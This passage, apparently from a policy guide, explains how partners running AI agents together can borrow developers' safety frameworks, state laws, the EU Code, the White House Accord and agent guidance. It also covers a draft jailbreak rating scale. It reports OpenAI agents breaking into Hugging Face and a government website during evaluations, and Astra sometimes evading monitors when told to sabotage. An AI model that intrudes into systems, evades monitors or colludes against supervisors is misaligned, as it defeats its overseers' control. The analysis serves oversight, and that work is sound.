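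Suppose the home buyer's assistant runs on Astra and the lender's agent runs on Claude, Anthropic's model. When the lender's security team learns that the assistant uses a Critical model, it will want to know where Claude falls on the same scale. Claude can't be placed on that scale because Anthropic's policy has no cybersecurity threshold. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 levels cover known and novel chemical and biological weapons, respectively, so a Claude model below CB-2 could be better or worse than Astra at breaking into a bank's computer systems.

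Even thresholds on the same subject use different baselines. OpenAI's High level for biology measures the help a novice gets beyond the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind defines its misuse levels relative to a world without generative AI, while Anthropic illustrates the baseline for CB-2 with the best models of 2023. A model could look like a large advance over one baseline and a modest one over another.

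The thresholds also differ in content. OpenAI would class a model as Critical if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it could produce a known, regulated biological agent from start to finish without human help. That ability alone wouldn't put a model at CB-2, which requires it to replace scarce expertise in developing novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

The frameworks also differ in what a threshold triggers. OpenAI's Critical level can stop development. At CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to the threats. The same label can also have different effects within one company. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra, which was rated Critical, as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, though OpenAI limited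 the most advanced cyber functions to selected testers. GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, went only to a small group of vetted customers in November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. A partner that knows only a model's level can't tell whether it will be able to buy the model or which functions will work.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 text, called the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. Astra met the Critical threshold less than a year and a half after OpenAI published it. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. But on 18 August, eleven days after OpenAI found that Astra might be Critical, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as future work.

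OpenAI did slow down, partly because, during a cyber evaluation, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards desired behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. OpenAI hadn't yet formally classed Astra as Critical, so it arguably stayed within the rule on halting. But a partner who had read "halt further development" in the framework might have expected a fuller stop.

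### Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite

A stopgap is useful only if it lasts as long as the partners need it, and Anthropic's framework is the best test of that so far. In September 2023, the company committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the dangerous thresholds, or if the company had put the stronger safeguards in place and checked that they were sufficient. Anthropic now says the old commitment applied whether or not other developers did the same.

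Version 3.0 ended that commitment on 24 February 2026, after about two years and five months. Anthropic now separates its own plans, which it expects to carry out regardless of what others do, from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It won't commit to following the recommendations on its own.

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others went on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found its earlier lists of specific controls too rigid for future models, and now prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make about the remaining risk. Ideally, it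 thinks, outside bodies would judge such arguments from every frontier developer.

Anthropic's (2026) announcement presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and add transparency. That version introduced regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, against which the company grades itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company completed an automated way to find weaknesses in its safeguards against biological weapons, a roadmap goal due by January 2027.

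Critics object to Anthropic's removal of its unilateral commitment to slow or stop. Nathan Calvin includes it in a list of the company's failings, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Other readers have argued that if Anthropic had always meant to be bound only when its rivals were, it could have written that condition into the policy from the start. They consider the change drastic because people had relied on the plain wording. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin with a list of costly choices, including strict filtering of biology requests and a delay to its Mythos model.

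The remaining commitment to delay is much narrower than the old one. It applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that meet the threshold for automating AI research. A model would qualify if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled, probably because of automated research. The ability to help with biological weapons wouldn't alone trigger the commitment.

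Later events partly support both sides. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. So a company without a binding pledge can still slow down at some disadvantage to itself. But nobody outside Anthropic could have required the delay or counted on it in advance. For partners drafting an agreement, the critics have the stronger point, because Anthropic removed the commitment while the situation it feared was still hypothetical, which shows that a developer can withdraw a promise before its partners need it.

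Smaller changes can also be frequent. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The May version revised the threshold for novel weapons, and the July version revised the one for automated research. Anthropic's online version history (Anthropic, 2026) describes both main edits in version 3.1 as having no significant effect on substance, but the policy's own change log mentions "some substantive changes" to the research threshold. The history also records that the company finished a round of evaluations three days late in 2024. The next version of the policy extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, which Anthropic said was to avoid rushed tests.

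Revisions can also make a framework stricter. Google DeepMind has published four versions since May 2024. The latest, described in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, introduced the lower "tracked" levels, so some assessments now begin earlier, and raised the security standard for misuse risks. OpenAI added stricter monitoring and isolation of its training systems after the Hugging Face incident. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes protections for research, internal use and public release. The company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra.

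### What the frameworks cover in a joint deployment

The frameworks mainly give partners evidence they couldn't produce themselves. A mortgage lender can't test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and it can't guard the weights on a supplier's servers. The developer does both and publishes some of its findings. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August assesses the danger from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The report rates catastrophic harm from some forms of misalignment as less likely in customers' use than inside Anthropic. It rates the safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to mitigate such harm if it did threaten in customers' use.

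Outsiders check part of this work. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. According to Mowshowitz, METR has also questioned the methods of a risk report while agreeing that the risk was low. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for it.

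A framework's safeguards can also interrupt a partner's work. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. If the monitor flags an action in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review it and continue. OpenAI warns that the task will stop outside ChatGPT, including in the programming interface that companies use to build agents. The home buyer's assistant could therefore halt after the lender has requested a credit report but before the buyer has accepted an offer. False alarms can affect long tasks and work with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

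A lack of alerts from the monitor also doesn't prove that the system is behaving safely. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, and that it was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, although in ordinary alignment tests Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

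The largest omission is interaction between agents. Each developer evaluates its own models, and none of the three frameworks requires testing them alongside another company's agent. OpenAI's comes closest, with a research category on models that undermine their safeguards, including by colluding with a model that is supposed to supervise them. But that category has little bearing on cases where two honest agents interpret "income" differently.

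The deployer's configuration is also mostly outside the frameworks. OpenAI reassesses a model when its deployment conditions change significantly, such as when OpenAI lets customers retrain it. Google DeepMind tries to test the kinds of system people are likely to build with a model. But neither company examines the instructions, tools and spending limits that a particular lender gives its agent. If the lender lets the agent make binding offers, it creates a risk that the supplier has not assessed.

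Ordinary operational harm falls far below the thresholds. If each of the 12 failed applications a day in the previous section's loan chain cost someone $300,000, the losses would total $3.6 million a day and take about 76 years to reach even $100 billion. A service with such losses would close long before then, without ever meeting OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Anthropic's threshold, existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, is at least as high.

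### State laws on publishing frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers that build the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish and explain any material change within 30 days of making it. The act doesn't require an independent audit of the framework. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents from January 2027.

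Partners should check which of a developer's documents the law applies to, because it may not be the best-known one. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May explaining how its practices align with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Its Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic likewise addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. Calvin complains that this document is weaker than Anthropic's main policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and contains no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally. A lender that cites the Responsible Scaling Policy in a contract, assuming California enforces all of it, may be relying on the wrong document.

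The state duties may not last either. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic shared with Congress a draft federal bill that would override significant parts of state law. Partners who need a supplier to keep publishing its framework should write that into the supply contract.

### How to use the frameworks in an agreement

The partners' agreement should first specify the version number and effective date of any safety policy it relies on, and each partner should keep a copy. "Anthropic's safety policy" could have meant any of five texts in the first half of a single year. With a copy of the agreed version, the partners can tell what has changed and decide whether to continue, but the supplier can still change its practices unless it signs the agreement too. Negotiations may take longer if the supplier signs. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, for example, reviews major contracts, including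 deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.

The next task is a crosswalk, a table that places each requirement in one framework beside its nearest counterpart in another. The partners should compare the ability each threshold describes, the evidence behind the developer's finding, and the safeguards that follow. They should ignore the names of the levels. For the assistant on Astra and the lender's agent on Claude, part of the table might look like this:

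| Question | OpenAI, for the assistant | Anthropic, for the lender's agent | Match | What the partners add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the model help a novice make a known biological weapon? | High level, against the tools of 2021 | CB-1, with no baseline year | Partial | Nothing, if both suppliers keep their safeguards on |
| Could it break into well-protected systems unaided? | Critical level, which Astra meets | No threshold | None | Ask Anthropic for its cyber test results; restrict both agents' network access |
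| Could it evade human control? | Research categories and a safeguards report | Threshold for misaligned AI, with regular risk reports | Partial | Logs and a stop control that don't depend on either model |
| What happens if a monitor objects during a task? | Task stops outside ChatGPT and Codex | No rule | None | A way to resume or cancel an unfinished application |
| Could it approve a loan on the wrong income? | Outside the framework | Outside the framework | None | Shared definitions and a joint test |

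An empty cell means only that the framework contains no requirement. Anthropic may well test Claude's hacking ability and restrict it under other policies, so the partners should ask before assuming there is no protection.

The crosswalk identifies most of the gaps, and the partners can add the rest from their hazard map. For each gap, they need to set their own requirement, restrict what the agents may do, or record in writing a decision to accept the risk. Government guidance and industry codes can supply some of the missing requirements.

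Finally, the partners need notice of changes, and the frameworks alone give them little. Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. If the company changes a safeguard but not the policy, it will generally report this in its next risk report, which could be six months away. California's 30-day limit starts when the change is made, so customers may learn of it afterwards. A supply contract should require advance notice where possible, and immediate notice where the supplier must act quickly for security reasons.

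The duty to give notice should cover more than changes to a framework's wording. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article that relies on the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic activated part of its existing policy in November. The article is weak evidence that this happened, but such an activation could change a supplier's safeguards while the framework's text stays the same. The contract should therefore also require notice when a model reaches a threshold, when the supplier relaxes a safeguard because of a competitor, and when a new monitor could stop customers' tasks.

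A small customer may not get these terms from a large developer. It can still assign someone to check the supplier's policy pages and model announcements every week, and limit what its agent may do until that person has updated the crosswalk.

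## Borrowing government guidance and industry codes

The crosswalk in the loan example left several gaps. Neither supplier's framework covers what happens to a half-finished application, what "income" means, or who deals with a loan that an agent approves in error. The lender and the assistant's company could write the missing requirements from scratch, but governments and industry groups have already published a lot of guidance, and some of it fits. Borrowing it saves drafting time and can settle disagreements, because each company may trust an outsider's text more than one written by the other's lawyers.

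### How to adopt a text and how to choose one

The quickest way to adopt a text is by reference. The contract names the document, its edition and the parts that apply, and the companies promise to follow them. A voluntary code then binds only those companies. They must also decide whether the promise covers later editions. A fixed edition is predictable but goes out of date, while an open reference lets an outside author change the companies' obligations without their consent. A reasonable compromise is to fix the edition and meet within a month of each new one to decide whether to adopt it. References to public bodies should include their successors, since the US centre that launched the agent standards programme in February 2026 had a new name by the autumn.

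The companies can also copy passages of guidance into their contract and edit them. Guidance tends to describe what "organisations should" do, whereas a contract needs a named company, a specific action and a record. Advice to keep people involved in important decisions might become "The lender's agent must not send a binding offer until a loan officer has approved it, and the lender must record who approved it and when." Editing takes longer than referring to the guidance, but the companies can leave out whatever doesn't apply to them.

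Six questions help in choosing a text:

- scope: does it apply to companies that use AI systems, or only to those that train models?
- precision: would two engineers who read it build roughly the same control?
- checkability: what record would show an outsider that a company had complied?
- ownership: who can change the text, and may the partners copy and edit it?
- cost: can the smallest partner afford to comply?
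- interaction: does it cover what passes between agents, or only each agent alone?

When a borrowed text has the wrong scope, the partners can often fix it easily, for example by replacing "the model provider" with "the lender". Imprecision is much harder to fix. If a text requires "robust controls" without specifying them, the partners still have to design the controls, and they may discover only after an accident that they had different ones in mind.

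Partners also need access to the text of any guidance they borrow. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the US government discussed a framework for evaluating models' cybersecurity risks with OpenAI and Anthropic but doesn't plan to publish the details. Developers are to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. A lender might be somewhat reassured that a model went through this process, but it can't put the requirements in a contract or find out what meeting them involves.

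### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act formally provides for a stopgap. Since August 2025 it has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products. All providers must document these models, with some exemptions for open-source ones. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this category.

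Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI because no harmonised standard was ready to explain how to meet these duties. The European Commission published it in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Most large developers signed it, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so partners should ask a supplier which chapters it has accepted.

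Articles 53 and 55 of the Act allow a provider to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears. The Code has less legal weight than the standard will have, because it carries no presumption of compliance. A provider that uses neither must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it must take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

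The Commission can also write technical rules itself. Under Article 41 it may adopt common specifications, for high-risk systems or for general-purpose models, if two conditions hold:

1. It has asked the European standards bodies for a harmonised standard, and they have refused, missed the deadline, departed from the request, or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights.
2. The EU has not published a reference to a suitable standard in its Official Journal and doesn't expect to within a reasonable period.

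For high-risk systems, the missed deadline of April 2025 appears to satisfy the first condition. Whether the second is met is a matter of judgement, since a late standard may still arrive soon. Common specifications are stronger than the Code because a provider that follows them gets the presumption of conformity. A provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Separately, Article 56 of the Act lets the Commission set common rules for general-purpose models if no adequate code exists.

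Both arrangements are interim standards in the sense used here. Providers may rely on the Code until a harmonised standard replaces it, and the Commission must repeal a common specification once the EU publishes a reference to a standard that covers the same requirements. Private partners can set their own requirements to end at the same event, so they don't have to guess how long the official standard will take.

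The Code's legal status doesn't transfer to everyone who borrows from it. If the lender copies the safety chapter into its contract, it will owe its partner a contractual duty, but that won't meet the Act's separate requirements for high-risk systems such as credit scoring. Following most of the chapter would also be a poor use of the lender's money, because it has no model weights to guard and no reason to study pandemic risks.

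Some of the smaller provisions are more useful. Under the transparency chapter, a signatory has 14 days, except in unusual circumstances, to answer a request for information from a company that builds on its model. The safety chapter sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from when the provider learns of it: two days for a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These deadlines are precise and easy to check, but slow for a live service. At 400 applications a day, the lender would handle 5,600 while it waited 14 days for an answer about the model, and 2,000 in the five days allowed for a breach report. The incident reports go to public authorities, so a partner that wants one has to ask for it in the contract.

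The Code's safety chapter lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the sources of risk that a provider should consider. But the provider considers them when it assesses its own model for very large harms, and the Code doesn't require it to test that model with the particular agents a customer will connect to it.

Partners that want a longer text to edit can start from a sample safety framework by METR (2025), which is in the public domain and draws mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter. The sample is written from a frontier developer's viewpoint, and METR warns that it may not fully follow the Code. A lender would mostly want the structure, with a place for each risk, the safeguard against it and the person responsible.

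### The White House Accord

The closest American counterpart is much shorter. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*. Each company commits to four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
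2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. Mondaq notes that it imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. The accord doesn't specify what an auditor must test. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that it sets up no common auditor or single testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The signatories also accepted that turning the steps into law later may make sense, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

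The accord had no timetable. CNA (2026), citing a White House statement, reports that members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, attended for xAI.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing controls on alignment and on unexpected access to technical systems |
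| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Each company seems free to set its own "minimum internal standards", although the phrase could easily be read as a common floor for the industry. The standards are described as internal, the accord makes each company responsible for its own technology, and the December statement lists no shared requirements. If two suppliers both announce on 31 January that they have met the milestone, a lender will know that each has a standard, but not whether either is strict or whether the two are similar.

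This form probably made the accord easier to sign. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposes industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). He still signed the accord and praised it publicly, but getting his signature, and perhaps others, required leaving common content out of the text.

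Partners can still use the four layers to organise their own duties. The lender's version might be limits on its agent, a compliance officer who tests them monthly, an outside security firm that repeats the test once a year, and a director who reads both sets of results. A start-up without an independent board would have to name someone else to read the results, such as an adviser who had no part in building the agent.

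The clause on access needs more editing. The accord covers "unintended" access and the December statement covers "unexpected" access, but in a joint process the meaning of both words depends on whose intentions and expectations count. The lender expects its agent to ask for a credit report, though the company behind the buyer's assistant might not. A list of the systems each agent may enter would remove the ambiguity, because connecting to any unlisted system would breach the agreement whatever anyone had expected. The accord provides for reports to the board but not to customers, so the lender can also ask its supplier for a summary of the external auditor's findings. How much weight the summary deserves depends on the auditor's independence.

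### The standards body that three developers are planning

The industry itself may set out what audits should cover in common. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees brokers in the United States. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported later that month that the companies planned to create the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

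The provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. Its planned work would fill some of the accord's largest gaps. Citing The Information, 李 (2026) reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that SAFA would support outside testing before a model's release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. A lender could then check whether a supplier's auditor was accredited, which is much easier than judging the auditor's competence.

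In September, the working group still hadn't decided whether SAFA would test models itself, settled how it would divide the work with the government's centre, CAISSI, or finalised its membership rules. The organisers expected Meta and many developers of open models to be outside the first round of assessments, although they could be included later if they had a sufficiently capable model. Some people in the industry feared that the body would become a barrier to smaller competitors, a concern that overlaps with competition law. One person who had worked with an earlier industry group doubted that a new organisation would solve much, since companies and policymakers sometimes create one mainly to answer public worry.

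As of early December 2026, SAFA doesn't appear to have launched, and it has published no standard that partners could adopt. Even if it opens on schedule, its first texts will probably cover testing and releasing individual models. A company signing a two-year agreement now could reasonably promise to consider SAFA's incident rules when they appear, but the agreement should include its own incident-reporting rules in the meantime.

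### A draft scale for jailbreaks

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has drafted a Jailbreak Rating Framework for grading jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards. Companies already have scales of this kind for ordinary software flaws, and the Forum wants one for jailbreaks that works across AI developers. So far the draft covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

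Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four components, each scored from zero to three. The first two below measure severity, and the other two measure how likely someone is to find and use the jailbreak.

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on what existing models or tools offer | Performs like a model without safeguards |
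| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes a great deal of money, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most, because it limits how far the other components can raise or lower the result. A jailbreak that anyone can find and use still matters little on this scale if it only helps people do what they could already do with other tools.

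That rule suits the Forum's purpose but makes the scale a poor guide to harm in a particular business. Suppose a home buyer finds a sentence that makes the lender's agent accept an invented salary. The trick doesn't help with a cyberattack, so it would score zero for capability gain, even if it cost the lender more than any other fault that year. The Forum says that a jailbreak with a zero score isn't necessarily harmless and that companies should handle it through their normal policies and security ratings. The lender and its partners would need a second scale for those cases, perhaps based on money lost and customers affected.

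The baseline also rises as ordinary models improve, so a technique that scores two today could score zero in 2028 even if it still does the same thing. A contract that requires a supplier to warn customers about every "high" jailbreak would therefore cover fewer techniques over time unless it specified the version of the scale and the date of the comparison.

For now the partners shouldn't use the scale in a contract, because the Forum calls version 1.0 a work in progress, is taking comments until 21 December 2026, and advises against relying on it before then. Tom's Hardware found it strikingly similar to an earlier draft that Anthropic developed with partners in its Glasswing cybersecurity programme, but couldn't confirm that the Forum built on that draft. The partners can safely use the four questions in internal discussions, since they give engineers from two companies a better basis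 for debate than whether a jailbreak is "serious".

### Government work on frontier developers

On 12 October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. The paper identifies challenges for developers of the most capable models and the technical practices they most urgently need. AISI believes that some risks now arise earlier, while a model is still in development, and that progress has moved faster than several of the methods companies use to manage them. It wants to work with industry on practices that could later inform formal standards, and is not trying to impose requirements.

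*AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the guidance as a response to gaps in how developers train and evaluate models. The guidance therefore fails the test of scope for most joint deployments, because the lender does neither. It is more useful as a source of questions for suppliers. AISI's software may help more directly. It includes Inspect, a free testing framework, and Transect, a newer tool for following what an agent did during a long evaluation. Two companies that use the same software will at least be able to compare their records.

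Australia intends to go further. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that on 10 November the Australian government announced plans for mandatory standards, with a regulator and significant penalties. Frontier companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and keep up with new rules. The government has not yet published draft legislation, a start date or the thresholds for who is covered. On the same day, it released a review of an incident in which OpenAI agents got into a government health website. The government considered OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, and the review recommended that the government consider making companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents within a set time. Partners can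 already set a time limit for such reports in their own contract.

### Guidance for companies that deploy agents

The texts discussed so far mostly address the companies that train the largest models. Lenders, insurers and shops need guidance on what an agent may do with their data and money, and more of that is available.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, released by its Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, is voluntary and deals specifically with agents. It has four parts: assess and limit the risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls throughout the agent's life, and equip end users to act responsibly. A company that follows it would give an agent only the tools and data its task requires, and decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, such as irreversible payments or deletions. The framework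 also discusses how to divide responsibility with outside suppliers. This makes it a good starting point for the lender, although "meaningful" approval is hard to check, because a log can record that a loan officer clicked a button but not whether she read the application.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is more general. It organises the work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and predates most of today's agents, but it includes a provision that companies should have contingency plans for failures in high-risk AI systems they get from third parties. The lender could use this provision to handle a loan application that stops halfway because the supplier's monitor has halted the assistant. NIST's newer principles on agent identity are more directly relevant, since each handoff requires one company to know whose agent it is dealing with. US federal publications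 like these are generally free of copyright in the United States, so companies can usually copy them freely.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, goes into more technical detail. Its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, from December 2025, describes common weaknesses, how an attacker might exploit them and possible defences. Three of the ten bear directly on joint deployments. "Insecure inter-agent communication" covers messages that an attacker can forge, alter or replay. "Cascading failures" covers a fault in one agent that spreads to others, and "agentic supply chain vulnerabilities" covers compromised third-party tools, models and other components. An engineer can turn much of this into tests, for example by sending the lender's agent a message with a false sender and checking that it refuses. OWASP's licence permits copying and editing with credit, but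 any published adaptation must carry the same licence.

OWASP's list focuses mainly on attackers, so it misses errors that arise without one. If the two agents define "income" differently, the loan decision will be wrong even if the message between them is authentic, encrypted and complete.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), an international group of researchers and developers, reviewed much of this field in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research. They identify ten principles for managing agents, which cover limiting an agent's access, tracing it, auditing its actions, testing it before launch and against attackers, keeping groups of agents stable, and ensuring that people can monitor, understand, interrupt and oversee agents. For each principle, they describe relevant governance in places including the US, China, Singapore and the EU, along with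 technical practices from industry. They find that the principles differ widely in maturity. Some already have tools that work across companies, while practice on multi-agent systems and agent supply chains is still a subject of research. Responsibility is spread among developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, so none of them can make agents reliable and secure alone.

This is a warning for anyone who hopes to copy a complete answer. The guidance is strongest on what a company can do with its own agent and weakest where two companies' agents meet:

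| Text | Written for | How definite it is | Interaction between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Model providers | Definite on deadlines and documents; broader on acceptable risk | A risk source to consider |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Four general commitments; dates set later | No |
| Jailbreak rating scale | Developers and teams that fix flaws | Numerical, but only a draft | No |
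| AISI's statement | Frontier developers | Priorities for future practice | Not its main subject |
| Singapore's agent framework | Companies that deploy agents | General advice with practical measures | Partly |
| NIST's identity tenets | Designers of identity systems | Design goals | Yes, on identity and access |
| OWASP's list | Security and development teams | Specific weaknesses and defences | Yes, mainly on attacks |

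### Clauses that partners can copy now

No single text would serve as the whole agreement between the lender and the assistant's company. They can assemble a useful part of it from several, with edits:

| Clause | Where it comes from | What the partners should change |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a partner's question about a model or agent within a fixed time | EU Code, transparency chapter | Keep 14 days for routine questions; allow hours for a live fault |
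| Report incidents by deadlines that depend on severity | EU Code, safety and security chapter | Send reports to partners as well as authorities; add financial and customer harm |
| Have an internal team and an outsider check the controls, and report to someone senior | White House Accord | Reduce the cost for small firms; say what each check must cover |
| Keep agents out of systems they have no permission to enter | White House Accord | Attach a list of permitted systems |
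| Give each agent its own identity, minimal and revocable access, and a log it cannot alter | NIST's identity tenets | Use identifiers that both companies' logs record |
| Get a person's approval before an irreversible action | Singapore's agent framework | Name the actions, the amounts and the person's role |
| Check the sender and integrity of every message between agents | OWASP's list | Apply it to shared files and tools too |
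| Keep a fallback for the failure of an outside system | NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* | Say who resumes or cancels an unfinished application |

The clause on access could read: "Each company's agents may connect only to the systems listed in Annex A. If an agent connects to any other system, its company must stop that agent and tell the other company within one hour." The companies can check a log to see whether they complied with this clause, whereas under the accord's own wording they would have to debate what they had intended.

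Except for the outside check, the first six clauses are cheap enough for most companies to adopt quickly. Message checks may require new software on both sides, and a fallback needs staff who can take over unfinished applications. A small partner could begin with the handoffs where a mistake is hardest to reverse, such as the acceptance of a loan offer.

These texts leave two of the gaps open. None of them defines "income", "approved" or "withdrawn" for a mortgage, so the partners have to write those definitions field by field. They also don't establish who pays when every agent followed its rules and the customer still lost money.

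## How military coalitions borrow national doctrine, and what they do about AI

Partners who don't want to assemble rules from several outside texts can apply one member's existing rules to everyone. In the loan example, the whole process could run under the lender's procedures. Military coalitions often do this when they have to start an operation before they have time to write joint rules. They have also had to work out how a member can follow another country's procedures without breaking its own law.

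### Why coalitions often lack common doctrine

The main US text on military coalitions is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Multinational Operations* (Joint Publication 3-16, 2019). It distinguishes an alliance, which rests on a formal agreement with broad, long-term aims, from a coalition, which nations form for a common action. Coalitions are typically ad hoc and deal with a single problem. NATO's members have had decades to agree on procedures, but the members of a new coalition may never have worked together. There is no standard template, so each alliance or coalition normally develops its own protocols and plans.

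*The Lead Nation Concept in Coalition Operations* (2000), a Multinational Interoperability Council white paper by Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the UK and the US, warns that without common doctrine, forces with different basic principles could work at cross-purposes even if their systems connect well.

Nations can do some of the work in advance. In the Asia-Pacific region, 31 nations developed standard operating procedures for multinational forces and have used them in exercises and real emergencies. The procedures exist before anyone knows who will join the next operation, so a new coalition can start from them.

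Even an agreed text doesn't apply automatically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise commanders to specify in the operation plan or order which standardisation agreements they will use.

### How a nation ratifies shared doctrine

NATO's allies write doctrine together, but each decides separately whether to accept it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025) describes the American procedure for NATO's higher-level publications:

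1. The Joint Staff's doctrine division circulates the NATO draft to the US services and commands, which note where it diverges from US doctrine.
2. Reviewers grade their comments as critical, substantive or editorial. A critical comment identifies a fault serious enough that a nation might refuse to ratify the text or might enter a reservation.
3. US representatives argue for their comments at meetings with the other allies.
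4. After a legal review, the head of the doctrine division signs the US position and the division sends it to NATO.
5. The US generally starts using a ratified text as soon as NATO issues it, though a service or command can ask for a delay if it gives reasons and proposes a date.

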